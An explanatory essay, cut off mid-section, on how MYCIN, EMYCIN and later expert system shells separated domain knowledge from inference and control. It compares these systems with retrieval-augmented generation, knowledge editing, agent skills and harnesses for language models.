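# Separating knowledge from behaviour: what expert system shells showed, and whether retrieval, knowledge editing and agent skills repeat it

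## How expert system shells separated knowledge from inference

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field, using facts and rules that its builders collected from experts in that field. Research groups wrote the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for jobs such as working out the structure of an organic molecule or choosing an antibiotic. The two main parts of a typical expert system are a *knowledge base*, which stores the facts and rules about the field, and an *inference engine*, a general program that selects which of them to apply, and when, to reach a conclusion.

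Removing the medical knowledge from a medical system built this way leaves a *shell*, an inference engine with editing and explanation tools but no domain knowledge. From the 1970s to the 1990s, shell developers worked on the promise that a new field would need only new knowledge. Developers who work with large language models now rely on similar promises. They replace the documents a model reads, change a single fact inside it, or give it written procedures, and they expect everything else to stay the same. The older promise held in some cases and failed in others, for reasons that are relevant to the newer ones.

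### A consultation with MYCIN

The design is easiest to follow in MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Work on it began at Stanford University in 1972 and brought together Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who wrote his doctoral dissertation on it. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, cite a year in which one in four people in the United States received penicillin and almost 90 per cent of the prescriptions were unnecessary. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory can identify the bacterium, which takes a day or two and sometimes longer.

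MYCIN's medical knowledge consists mainly of *production rules*, if-then statements that an inference engine can apply. In Rule 037, a typical example, if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory dye test), is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number from -1 to 1 for how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, counted 450 such rules and 500 to 1,000 facts, such as the list of body sites that are normally sterile.

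The engine applies this knowledge by *backward chaining*. It starts from a goal and looks for rules that conclude it, then for rules or answers that establish their conditions. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation that shows these steps. The goal is to identify a bacterium from the patient's blood. MYCIN first asks whether the laboratory has identified it. Without an answer there, the engine retrieves the rules that conclude an identity, including Rule 003. That rule applies if the blood sample came from a sterile source, which it did, and if the organism resembles known members of its category. The category therefore becomes the new goal, and the engine tries Rule 037, which concludes it. The stain and shape are already in the record, and the condition about oxygen holds with a certainty of 0.8, derived from another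 rule. The remaining condition is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule concludes this, so MYCIN asks the user in question 15.

If the doctor types "no", the engine gives the whole "if" part the certainty of its weakest condition, which is 0.8 when the other findings are certain. It multiplies this by the rule's own 0.8 and records 0.64 for Enterobacteriaceae. Rule 003 can then propose the members of that family that match the organism. The engine tries every rule that bears on a goal, unless one settles it with certainty, and treats a total between -0.2 and 0.2 as still unknown. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle shows the final output for a 55-year-old man with a blood infection, which lists four possible organisms and one drug, gentamicin, that covers all four, with the dose calculated from his weight.

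The same rules could produce a different conversation if the engine used forward chaining, which starts from the data and applies whatever rules match. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 collection of the project's papers, points out that the argument is equally valid in either direction but the system behaves quite differently. Behaviour here means which questions the system asks and in what order, how it weighs the evidence, and what it does or declines to do. MYCIN, for instance, tells the doctor when too many facts are missing for a reliable conclusion.

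Part of a system's behaviour comes from *control knowledge*, the knowledge of which goal, question or rule to take first. Doctors complained that MYCIN asked questions in an unfamiliar order. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the 1984 book, the builders then drew up a set of questions for the program to ask as soon as a new culture came up, and accepted that some of them would be unnecessary. Such a set has little to do with bacteria, and could be stored in either the engine or the knowledge base. MYCIN's practice of asking about positive cultures before negative ones once depended on the order of a list deep in the program's code. Davis and colleagues moved it into a rule about rules, which people could read and change.

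### Why the Stanford group wanted the parts separate

The first motive, learned from experience, was to make programs easier to change. Buchanan recalls that the expert programs of about 1965 to 1975 began as collections of algorithms and tricks, and that their builders found they gained knowledge through long correction and hardly ever in bulk. Asking the specialists to tell everything they knew had been useless. The MYCIN group instead talked through difficult patients and drew out one inference at a time, and Shortliffe could soon show Cohen and Stanton Axline, a specialist in infectious disease, what their latest rules did. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, traces the aim back to John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who in 1958 wanted a program that people could modify by giving it new statements, without reprogramming it. MYCIN comes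 close to this because its software files each rule under the conclusion it reaches. A new rule can simply be "added to the pot", as Davis and colleagues put it, and the engine will find it without anyone having to alter another rule.

Explanation mattered almost as much, because the group had noticed that physicians tended to reject programs that delivered conclusions as dogma. MYCIN's rules use medical vocabulary, and the program can read them as well as run them. A doctor facing question 15 can therefore type WHY, and the program prints its current goal, the conditions of Rule 037 that already hold, the one still open, and what the rule would conclude if that one held too. Typing WHY again moves up the chain of reasoning to Rule 003, and HOW shows the evidence for any condition. This assumes that displaying a rule reasonably explains what the program did. Davis and colleagues state this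 assumption and argue for it, chiefly on the grounds that the rules came from experts trying to set out their own reasoning, but they do not prove it.

The group also hoped to apply the method to other fields, but was careful early on about which ones. According to Davis and colleagues, a suitable field has a generally accepted vocabulary but is not so settled that every certainty factor would be 1. Only a few things may interact at once, since a rule with more than about six conditions becomes unwieldy. The engine must also be able to establish each condition without disturbing the others, because otherwise the result depends on the order in which the evidence comes in. Even if the engine works as promised, it is general only across fields that meet these requirements.

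### Three tests of the separation

"Separate" can mean several things, and a system may be separate in one of them only.

A system passes the *substitution test* if one domain's knowledge can be replaced with another's while the rest stays fixed. William van Melle, a member of the Stanford group, tried this in 1974 by replacing MYCIN's knowledge of infectious diseases with fifteen rules from a Pontiac service manual about the car's horn circuit. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that this produced a working consultation about horns. MYCIN passed, but the test was easy because the rules involved no uncertainty and left much of its machinery for weighing evidence unused. The separation was also not quite complete, since the engine's code used the word "organism" in places where it meant "cause". This work led to EMYCIN, a shell that van Melle, Scott and colleagues present in *The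 Emycin Manual* as the domain-independent core of MYCIN.

In the *local change test*, someone changes one item of knowledge and checks that what follows from it changes and nothing else does. Suppose specialists decide to count one more body site as normally sterile, and an editor adds it to MYCIN's list. Every rule that uses the list should then treat cultures from that site differently, and patients with cultures from elsewhere should get the same advice as before. The edit fails if a rule still applies the old list, perhaps because its author wrote the list out by hand, or if the advice changes for a patient whose case has no connection with the site.

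The *reuse test* is whether the same knowledge can serve a purpose other than the one it was written for. Rule 037 was written to reach a diagnosis, and the WHY command also uses it to explain why MYCIN is asking a question, so it passes. MYCIN's choice of drugs at first failed because the builders could not fit the procedure into rules and wrote it as ordinary program code. The explanation system therefore had no rules to display and could not justify a therapy as it justified a diagnosis. William Clancey, also at Stanford, later rewrote this part so that an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them. MYCIN could then explain its choice of drugs, although part of the procedure still lay outside the rules.

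### The modern counterparts

A large language model generates text a fragment at a time, using *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights hold what the model knows, along with much of how it reasons and what it refuses. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that this is a problem because it combines knowledge, procedure and policy in one artefact. To update a single fact, such as a country's head of state, developers must retrain or patch the model and risk side effects on its other abilities.

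*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) does not change the model's weights. Software fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the model with the question. Zhou and colleagues describe the gain as a change from recall to recognition, because the model can use a fact in the passages without having memorised it. The document store closely resembles a knowledge base.

*Knowledge editing* means changing a trained model's weights so that it holds a different fact. Someone editing MYCIN could open its list of sterile sites and see the entry to change, but a trained model has no such entry because its knowledge is spread over a great many weights.

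An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Skills are an unusual successor to the knowledge base because they contain mostly procedure. MYCIN's experts were not supposed to have to worry about the order of steps, but in a skill that order is written out for anyone to edit.

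The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its tools, files, memory and instructions. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four things a system must have to count as one: a loop, tools that act on an environment, management of the limited text the model can work with at once, and some control that works even when the model doesn't follow instructions. A harness does not need any particular model. De Macedo calls the model the engine, which suggests a comparison with expert system shells.

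An empty shell was meant to contain no domain knowledge, so the comparison with a language model is loose. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* includes a sample session with a knowledge base about business problems that held one rule, on payroll. When the user reported a problem with inventory, the program printed that it was unable to make any conclusion. A language model with an empty document store will usually answer anyway, from its weights. Telling a model a fact also differs from adding it to a knowledge base. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can write the welcome letter, but its answer to the next user will not reflect the news. Anything a developer adds from outside, whether a document or a skill, may therefore conflict with what the model already holds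 on the same subject, and the substitution test has to establish which of the two prevails.

It is also unclear how cleanly the harness can be separated from the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model, and execution and memory to the harness. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that division, reporting that developers now use specific harnesses in the later stages of training leading models, which makes the harness part of how the agent behaves. Changing the harness may then change more than the available tools. Buchanan had already encountered a milder case, in which the engine contained knowledge from the start. In MACSYMA, a program for symbolic mathematics, virtually all the knowledge was in the methods, and he acknowledged that the distinction between knowledge and methods "is not always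 a sharp one".

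## EMYCIN and what happened when it was given new domains

Van Melle tried MYCIN on car horn faults in 1974, and *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reproduces his reasons for the choice. The 1975 Pontiac service manual gave most of its advice as decision trees that branch on the results of mechanical tests, and MYCIN's rules amount to a decision tree that branches on laboratory results. Writing rules to diagnose a machine also requires understanding it, and the horn circuit is fairly simple. One of his fifteen rules covers a horn that stays silent although its relay, the switch that feeds it current, clicks when the driver presses the button. If a test lamp connected to the relay's green-wire terminal does not light, the rule concludes with certainty that the mechanic should replace the relay.

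MYCIN's engine ran these rules much as it had run the medical ones. The trial exposed several shortcuts in the code, including the use of "organism" to mean "cause". This was only a matter of naming, and it caused no problems as long as every cause was an organism.

The group then turned the emptied program into a tool for other builders. They named it EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN", a phrase suggested by the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg. EMYCIN kept MYCIN's rule format, its backward chaining and its *context tree*, the hierarchy of things a consultation is about. In MYCIN, the patient is at the top of this tree and the patient's cultures and organisms are below. Most of the new work went into helping people write knowledge bases. A builder could type PROBLEM = PAYROLL AND EMPLOYEES > 1000 as the condition of a rule, and EMYCIN would translate it into English, store it and immediately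 run a test case on it. The group also rebuilt MYCIN on top of the shell, so that the infectious-disease rules became one knowledge base among several. In the manual, van Melle and colleagues limited their claim to "one class" of expert program, the rule-based consultant.

### Aircraft wings and bleeding disorders

The horn example had used very little of the inference engine. A harder trial came from structural engineering, where a program called MARC simulates how objects such as bridges and reactor vessels behave under load. Engineers usually know what they want MARC to examine, but they need about a year to learn which of its many options to choose. In *SACON*, Bennett, Creary and colleagues (1978) describe an adviser that recommends which ones to use. Three of them worked at Stanford, and the fourth, Robert Melosh of the MARC company, supplied the knowledge.

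In a sample consultation, Melosh asks for advice on the wing of a Boeing 747. SACON asks him 26 questions about the wing's material, size, weight, supports and expected loads, then uses simple mathematical models to estimate stresses and deflections from his answers. Rules convert these numbers into named behaviours. Rule 050, for example, concludes that fatigue is one of a part's behaviours if the part is metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 per cent, the relative stress exceeds 0.9 and the load will recur between 1,000 and 10,000 times. SACON works out the worst behaviours of the whole structure and uses them to choose among 36 classes of analysis. For the wing, it chooses "general-inelastic" and lists MARC features to switch on.

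Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that the finished knowledge base had 170 rules and about 140 parameters, the attributes that the rules refer to. Spelling out the task and the rules took about two person-months of the expert's time, and implementing and testing them took about as much again, a total of roughly four hours a rule. The parts of EMYCIN that ran consultations, answered questions and explained conclusions needed no significant reprogramming.

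They did find a few places where EMYCIN's medical origins had "unduly influenced" its design, notably the wording it used to ask questions and give advice. This qualifies the claim Bennett and colleagues made about three years earlier that the general facilities had "worked without modification" in every field so far, from car horns to psychiatry. Each repair was small. But nobody had noticed the medical assumptions until someone used EMYCIN outside medicine, so earlier successes with medical knowledge bases could not have shown that the shell was free of them.

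SACON also left a large part of the engine unused, because none of its rules has a certainty factor below 1. Its mathematical models deliberately estimate extreme loads, and Bennett and Engelmore considered the rules accurate enough, given that caution, to state their conclusions as certain. The horn rules had not involved uncertainty either. The two trials furthest from medicine therefore did not test whether MYCIN's way of weighing evidence would work in other fields.

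CLOT, which did weigh evidence, was again a medical system. It advised doctors on whether a patient had a bleeding disorder, and of which type. Blood clots in two stages. Blood cells called platelets first form a quick plug, and then a firmer clot forms, which depends on a chain of enzymes. A defect in either stage can cause prolonged bleeding. CLOT judged which stage was faulty from the patient's history, then again from six laboratory measurements, and went on to a detailed diagnosis only if the two judgements agreed. In one sample case, a 90-year-old woman had delayed bleeding into a joint and a family history of bleeding disorders. CLOT concluded with a certainty of 0.97 that she had a defect in the enzyme chain, and listed haemophilia A among the possible causes.

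Bennett built CLOT, a 63-rule system, with a third-year medical student in about three days. They spent the first day on the medical concepts and the strategy of diagnosis, and the other two entering parameters and rules. This took about 60 person-hours, or one hour per rule, compared with four hours per rule for SACON. Bennett and Engelmore credit part of the speed to better tools. By then, EMYCIN could help the builder set up the context tree, accept rules in shorthand and warn when a new rule overlapped an old one. The comparison is weak, though, because CLOT was a prototype written to study the early stages of collecting knowledge, and no specialist had refined its rules, whereas the SACON figure includes testing. The builders expected that adding expert detail would now go faster, but acknowledged that they had not had the chance to find out.

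The people who reported these successes had also built the systems, and Melosh was both SACON's expert and a co-author of the first report on it. Bennett and Engelmore do not measure how often either program's advice was right. MYCIN had undergone a stricter test, in which specialists from outside Stanford disagreed with its recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own experts. The SACON and CLOT trials are good evidence that people could express the knowledge of a new field in EMYCIN's form, and that the engine would then use it to run a sensible consultation, but they are much weaker evidence about expert performance.

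### Which problems fitted

Other builders used EMYCIN in several more fields. PUFF interpreted lung function tests and could take measurements directly from the instruments. GRAVIDA dealt with complications of pregnancy, and other systems gave advice on electronics, tax and software. In *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*, Van Melle (1979) already drew general conclusions about where the shell would apply, based on several medical systems and one in engineering.

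*Major Lessons from This Work* gives the fullest list of EMYCIN's requirements. The data must be a "snapshot", a set of findings that will not change while the program reasons about them. The builder must list the possible answers beforehand, such as MYCIN's 120 organisms, SACON's 36 classes of analysis or CLOT's 13 diagnoses. The engine collects evidence for and against the items on the list. It cannot build an answer from smaller pieces, and it cannot undo a step and try another, since it follows every relevant path anyway. The field must also have a limited vocabulary and problems that take an expert some time but not dozens of hours.

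SACON met these conditions even though it dealt with aircraft wings rather than infections. It recommended a method of analysis, while MYCIN named a cause, but both programs matched a description against a ready-made list. Clancey later called this pattern heuristic classification and used it to explain why EMYCIN had suited such different fields.

Some medical problems did not fit EMYCIN. One was MYCIN's choice of drugs, because finding the smallest suitable combination means comparing whole combinations, which the rules could not conveniently express. VM monitored patients on breathing machines, whose condition changes from hour to hour, and ONCOCIN advised on courses of cancer treatment. Both needed tight control over the order of steps, and the Stanford group gave up the EMYCIN framework for them because adapting it would have meant rethinking the definitions of all its parts. Moving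 from blood infections to aircraft wings had been easier than moving from diagnosis to monitoring within a hospital, and the group concluded that EMYCIN's value depended more on how closely a problem resembled diagnosis than on the subject matter.

EMYCIN partly passed the substitution test. Builders could replace the subject matter but not the kind of task, because the engine was made for one kind.

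Even where the task fitted, a new field needed an *inference structure*, which is Bennett and Engelmore's term for the main steps by which the reasoning gets from data to conclusion. Neither the engine nor a list of facts provides this. In SACON the steps run from the loads on each part, through numerical stresses, named behaviours and the worst case for the whole structure, to a recommended analysis. Bennett and Engelmore report that without such an outline, the expert typically produces "a confused and unusable web of facts". They suspected from experience, but did not test, that when a knowledge base fails, a badly chosen inference structure is as likely to be at fault as a badly chosen notation. This matters for shells because a shell supplies the notation, which its developers might have hoped was the difficult part.

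SACON's builders worked out much of its structure by what they called playing EMYCIN. The knowledge engineer, who turns an expert's knowledge into rules, acted as the program and asked Melosh for rules in the order backward chaining would need them, from the final goal down to facts a user could supply. These sessions led to major advances in the rule base and taught Melosh in detail how the program worked, which helped him write more rules. Bennett and Engelmore thought the discipline was good for the expert, and it may well have been. It also meant that the knowledge of structural engineering was fitted to backward chaining as it was collected, even though the engine did not depend on that domain.

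### What the later shells fixed in advance

Boley (1988), in *Expert-System Shells*, provides terms for this outcome. He separates an expert system's *domain*, such as medicine or engineering, from its *category*, such as diagnosis, configuration or planning, and notes that people often say "application" without distinguishing the two. He calls an expert system with its domain knowledge removed a special-purpose shell, which can change domain but keeps its category. A general-purpose shell is instead a set of parts that a programmer can use to build a system of any category in any domain.

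The shells of the late 1970s and 1980s range between these poles. Some were research tools and others were commercial products.

| Tool | Where it came from | What it fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| KAS | PROSPECTOR, an adviser on mineral exploration | A network that links evidence to hypotheses |
| EXPERT | Rutgers University, originally for classification problems | A list of possible findings, a list of possible conclusions, and rules between them |
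| M.1 | EMYCIN | Backward chaining from a goal |
| S.1 | EMYCIN | Backward chaining within a procedure that the developer writes |
| OPS5 | Carnegie Mellon University's models of human thinking | Forward chaining, with a built-in policy for choosing among matching rules |
| KEE | A set of components written in the language LISP | The kinds of notation on offer, but no particular category of task |
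| CLIPS | NASA's Johnson Space Center | Forward chaining, with priorities that the developer can set |

S.1 is the most direct response to the experience with EMYCIN. The company Teknowledge sold it, and Clancey, Scott and Bennett, all from the Stanford work, were among the inventors on the firm's patent. Erman, Clancey and colleagues, in *Knowledge engineering tool*, object that EMYCIN's rules both expressed expert judgement and controlled the order of tasks. They move control of the order into a separate *control block*, a short procedure in a language of its own. In their example, a car repair adviser, the control block makes the program establish the symptoms, then the cause, then a recommendation, and finally ask the user to check the repair. The rules contain only knowledge about cars, such as that a loose fan belt is enough to explain the fault, so they would hold equally well in a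 consultation that followed another order.

A general-purpose shell such as KEE is not limited to a single category because it leaves more decisions to the developer. It provides rules and *frames* (records that describe an object by its named properties), and the developer decides how to reason with them. This makes the substitution test easier to pass but less informative, because the more a developer has to write for each new system, the less is carried over from the old one. Even an ordinary programming language can be used in any domain. Boley thought no existing shell was likely to suit every purpose, and he advised organisations to keep a few people who could build or adapt one themselves. Gevarter's 1987 review for NASA, *The Nature and Evaluation of Commercial Expert System Building Tools*, related functions such as diagnosis and design to the mechanisms that could carry them out,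 so a buyer had to know the task before choosing the tool.

The closest thing to a fair contest between shells took place in 1980 and is described in Waterman and Hayes-Roth's *An investigation of tools for building expert systems* (1982). It compared eight tools, including EMYCIN, KAS, EXPERT and OPS5, on the problem of helping staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory find and contain a spill of oil or chemicals. Part of the job is to trace the spill upstream by checking at each junction of the drains whether it is visible. The team using EXPERT wrote that part as a short FORTRAN program, which the shell called to get the number of the drain nearest the source. MYCIN's builders had also written a program for the part that chose drugs. The contest could not show which tool was best, because developers of the tools did much of the work themselves, had only a few days, and tackled different parts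 of the problem.

OPS5 and CLIPS had the longest influence on practical software. Digital Equipment Corporation used OPS5 for XCON, which configured its computer orders. NASA wrote CLIPS in C in the mid-1980s because LISP-based tools were expensive and hard to run on ordinary computers. Programmers still use CLIPS. Business-rule engines such as Drools descend from the same forward-chaining tradition. Insurers, lenders and public agencies use them to decide who qualifies for a policy, loan or benefit, and can change the conditions without rewriting the surrounding software.

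These uses resemble the conditions in which EMYCIN worked. An application form is a snapshot of data with a limited vocabulary, and the answer usually comes from a short list, such as accept, refuse or refer to a person. They also avoid much of the work of getting knowledge from an expert, because the organisation makes the rules itself and has often already written them down. In that respect a modern rule engine is closer to the horn circuit, whose rules came from a manual, than to MYCIN.

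## Procedure hidden in the order of MYCIN's rules

The builders of SACON and CLOT kept EMYCIN's engine and supplied new knowledge. In his doctoral work at Stanford, William Clancey instead kept MYCIN's medical rules and wrote a new program to use them. The program, a tutor for medical students called GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It tested whether the rules could be reused, and the test looked easy because the rules were in readable medical language, specialists had judged MYCIN's advice favourably, and the WHY and HOW commands already displayed the rules to users.

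GUIDON discussed a patient with the student and compared the student's reasoning with MYCIN's. About 200 tutoring rules, none of them medical, determined when it asked a question, gave a hint or presented a conclusion. These rules were easy to reuse in other fields. Clancey (1986) reports in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that connecting them to SACON's knowledge base took about an hour. GUIDON could then quiz a student on whether a floor section counted as a beam or a plate.

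The trouble came from MYCIN's medical knowledge. In one session, the patient was 34 and had signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*, citing the patient's age. GUIDON replied that age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule naming *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55. The rule had other conditions, which MYCIN had not yet established, and nothing in it marked age as the condition that pointed to the organism. GUIDON would also have rejected any other evidence the student offered.

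Clancey went back through MYCIN's roughly 400 rules to find out what was missing. He bases his argument on this close reading and on transcripts like the one above, not on measurements of what students learned.

### The five conditions of Rule 535

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, takes apart a rule about alcoholism. Rule 535 has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
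2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is more than 17 years old.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all the conditions hold, there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The notation does not distinguish between the conditions, but they serve three different purposes.

Conditions 1 to 3 set the context. The engine tests a rule's conditions from top to bottom, so it determines whether the patient has meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, before it considers any particular bacterium. About 40 rules repeat this general-to-specific strategy in their opening conditions. The knowledge base does not state the hierarchy of diseases that the strategy follows, or even that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

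*NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, identifies another principle hidden in condition 2, that circumstantial evidence counts for less when there is laboratory evidence. Rule 535 has a companion for patients whose laboratory samples do show organisms, and that rule gives alcoholism less weight. The rule authors never wrote the principle down. They applied it separately in 40 pairs of rules, so a specialist who disagreed with it would have had to find and edit them all.

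The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, on the social assumption that children are not. Only condition 5, alcoholism, is medical evidence for *Diplococcus*. Alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which can carry bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and drinking also weakens the body's defences.

Suppose someone swaps conditions 4 and 5, and the patient is a six-month-old whose age is not yet on record. Under the original rule, MYCIN establishes the age, finds that condition 4 fails and moves on. Under the altered rule, it first asks the doctor whether the baby has a recent history of alcoholism. The doctor says no and the rule fails, as before. The swap changes only the conversation with the doctor. For any patient, both versions reach the same conclusion with the same certainty, because "A and B" means the same as "B and A" and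 the engine takes the lowest certainty among the conditions, whatever their order.

If the baby's age is already on record, the swap has no effect, because MYCIN has a preview step, described in *Additional Knowledge Structures*, that skips a rule when any of its conditions is already known to be false. The preview step works here only if the rule includes the age condition, so the rule still needs a condition that has no bearing on the disease.

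Clancey found that the vast majority of rules had only one condition left once he set aside the context and screening conditions. Most of such a rule specified when to use it. The rule authors sometimes wrote a screening relation as a separate rule, such as one that rules out heart surgery for anyone who has never had an operation. Elsewhere they placed a condition about surgery before one about neurosurgery. Neither form states that heart surgery or neurosurgery is a kind of surgery.

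### The plan in Rule 092

Rule 092 starts the consultation. Its conditions have MYCIN gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. Its conclusion is to determine the best therapy. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this "a procedure, not a logical conjunction". The conditions are steps, and their order matters, as it does for lines in a program. XCON's much larger rule base also mixed control with subject matter.

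Clancey drew a diagram with the other rules beneath Rule 092 to see the plan. This gave him MYCIN's inference structure, the tree of goals that Bennett and Engelmore had found so important in SACON. He then listed the goals in the order in which MYCIN settled them. MYCIN first establishes whether there is an infection, then which kind, whether any cultures are contaminated, whether the growth in the others is significant, and which organism it is. It then turns to circumstantial evidence and works down again, from meningitis to bacterial meningitis to particular bacteria. This is a sensible plan that a student could learn from, but nobody could read it in the knowledge base because it came from how the conditions of many rules fitted together.

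MYCIN tried rules that concluded about the same goal in numerical order, which was simply the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, then whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, then about two infections of the throat and ear, and then whether the patient had lost their spleen. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both bear on *Diplococcus*, while the three between them concern a different bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*. The spleen question came so late because its rule had a higher number, so a student who wondered about the order could learn nothing about medicine from the explanation.

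This did little harm when MYCIN gave advice, because it tried every relevant rule anyway and could reach the same diagnosis even if it asked its questions in a disorderly sequence. The fault became serious only when Clancey used the rules for teaching, because a student has to learn how to choose the next question.

### Four layers behind the steroids rule

Rule 543 opens with the same three conditions as the alcoholic rule, then checks whether the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1), all Gram-negative rods. Clancey used this rule to separate four layers of knowledge.

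| Layer | What it contains | In the case of the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan for what to consider next | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | Categories that a strategy can use to find relevant knowledge | Steroid treatment is one of several things that weaken a patient's defences; Gram-negative rods are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |
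| Inference rule | A link from evidence to conclusion | Steroids suggest Gram-negative rods |
| Support | The reason the link holds | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

MYCIN could display only its inference rules. Its strategy and some of the structure were implicit in the order of the rules' conditions, which produced the right behaviour. The support for the rules was absent. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient has weakened defences, and the user types WHY three times. The replies go from weakened defences to suppressed immunity, then to steroids, and then to Rule 543 and its list of organisms. Each reply is accurate, but none explains how steroids are related to *E. coli*.

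Other MYCIN advice had the same gap. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of serious *Pseudomonas* infections, for which MYCIN recommended carbenicillin with a second antibiotic. The rule did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other. Wallis and Shortliffe attribute such omissions to people writing rules largely for efficiency. Their prototype let the builder attach a short written justification to a rule.

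Asking the experts for more rules would probably not have filled the gap. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. An expert can do without the reasons in ordinary cases because the reasons stay the same from one patient to the next. Clancey tried supplying the reasons himself by writing a program that related MYCIN's 40 rules on bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry to the symptoms. For the alcoholic rule, the program printed that drinking lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs.

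### From meta-rules to NEOMYCIN

MYCIN already had a way to control the order of its rules. Randall Davis had introduced *meta-rules*, rules about which other rules to use first, such as the one that put positive cultures before negative ones. Under Meta-Rule 002, if the patient has a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning Gram-positive rods, with a certainty of 0.4.

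Meta-rules changed the order in which MYCIN tried its rules, and people could read and edit them. But Meta-Rule 002 combines a general principle, that one should consider common causes first, with a fact about pelvic infections, that Enterobacteriaceae cause them more often than Gram-positive rods do, and states neither explicitly. An infection with different common causes would need another meta-rule based on the same unstated principle. Davis had moved control out of the ordinary rules, but his meta-rules still mixed it with medical knowledge. He could not simply have written more general meta-rules, because they would have had no categories to refer to. MYCIN's notation did not consistently distinguish evidence from hypotheses, or causes from subtypes.

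Clancey and Reed Letsinger therefore reorganised the knowledge base and called the new system NEOMYCIN. Some of the strategy came from tapes of Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. Beckett's advice to students often contained no medical terms. For example, he told them to ask a few general questions before narrowing their focus.

NEOMYCIN's meta-rules are equally general. Clancey (1983) prints two of them in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design*. Under the first, the program pursues a more specific form of the current hypothesis if there is one it has not yet pursued. Under the second, it concludes that a finding is absent if the finding belongs to a class that is absent in this case. The medical knowledge consists of plain statements, for example that meningitis is a kind of infection and that neurosurgery is a kind of surgery, so nobody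 has to put a condition about surgery in front of every condition about neurosurgery.

The second meta-rule generalises MYCIN's screening rules. In a sample consultation with the 1981 version, a possible fungal infection makes leukaemia relevant. NEOMYCIN first asks whether the patient has any condition that weakens the body's defences, since a "no" would have ruled out leukaemia and many other things.

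By 1986 about 75 meta-rules, grouped into 29 tasks, controlled every question and every inference. The system no longer chained backward through the medical rules. According to Clancey, backward chaining had served only to narrow the hypotheses and screen questions in MYCIN's diagnostic phase, and the meta-rules now did both. Part of what looked like general reasoning in MYCIN's engine had depended on how people arranged the medical rules.

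The change helps with the local change test as well as with teaching. If someone adds a new kind of infection to the hierarchy, the existing meta-rules can use it without being edited. Clancey and Tim Thompson also reused the diagnostic procedure in another field, in a program that diagnosed faults in sand castings.

The separation was still incomplete. A meta-rule that makes the program consider common causes before rare but serious ones is easy to write, but someone must then label the causes of each disorder as common or serious. Clancey acknowledged in 1986 that the meaning of such a label depends on how the program uses it. NEOMYCIN's knowledge no longer prescribed one fixed order of questions, but it was still organised for diagnosis. Later work on task-specific methods directly addressed this dependence on the task.

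Reorganising MYCIN's rules took many hours with the people who wrote them, who had to explain what the individual conditions were for. The published sample consultation came from a reduced version of NEOMYCIN with only one or two rules for most hypotheses, so it shows how NEOMYCIN reasons but not that it diagnosed better than MYCIN. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) warns more generally that if a builder replaces the advice to ask general questions first with the exact conditions under which it applies, such as being in a hurry, the program needs more data and may fail to follow the advice where it would have helped.

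### The tetracycline rule

NEOMYCIN made strategy and structure explicit but did little to make support explicit. Clancey's main example of missing support dates from April 1975, in his first months on the MYCIN project, when he wrote an essay about why he found one short rule so hard to understand: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He knew all the words but could not see why the rule was correct.

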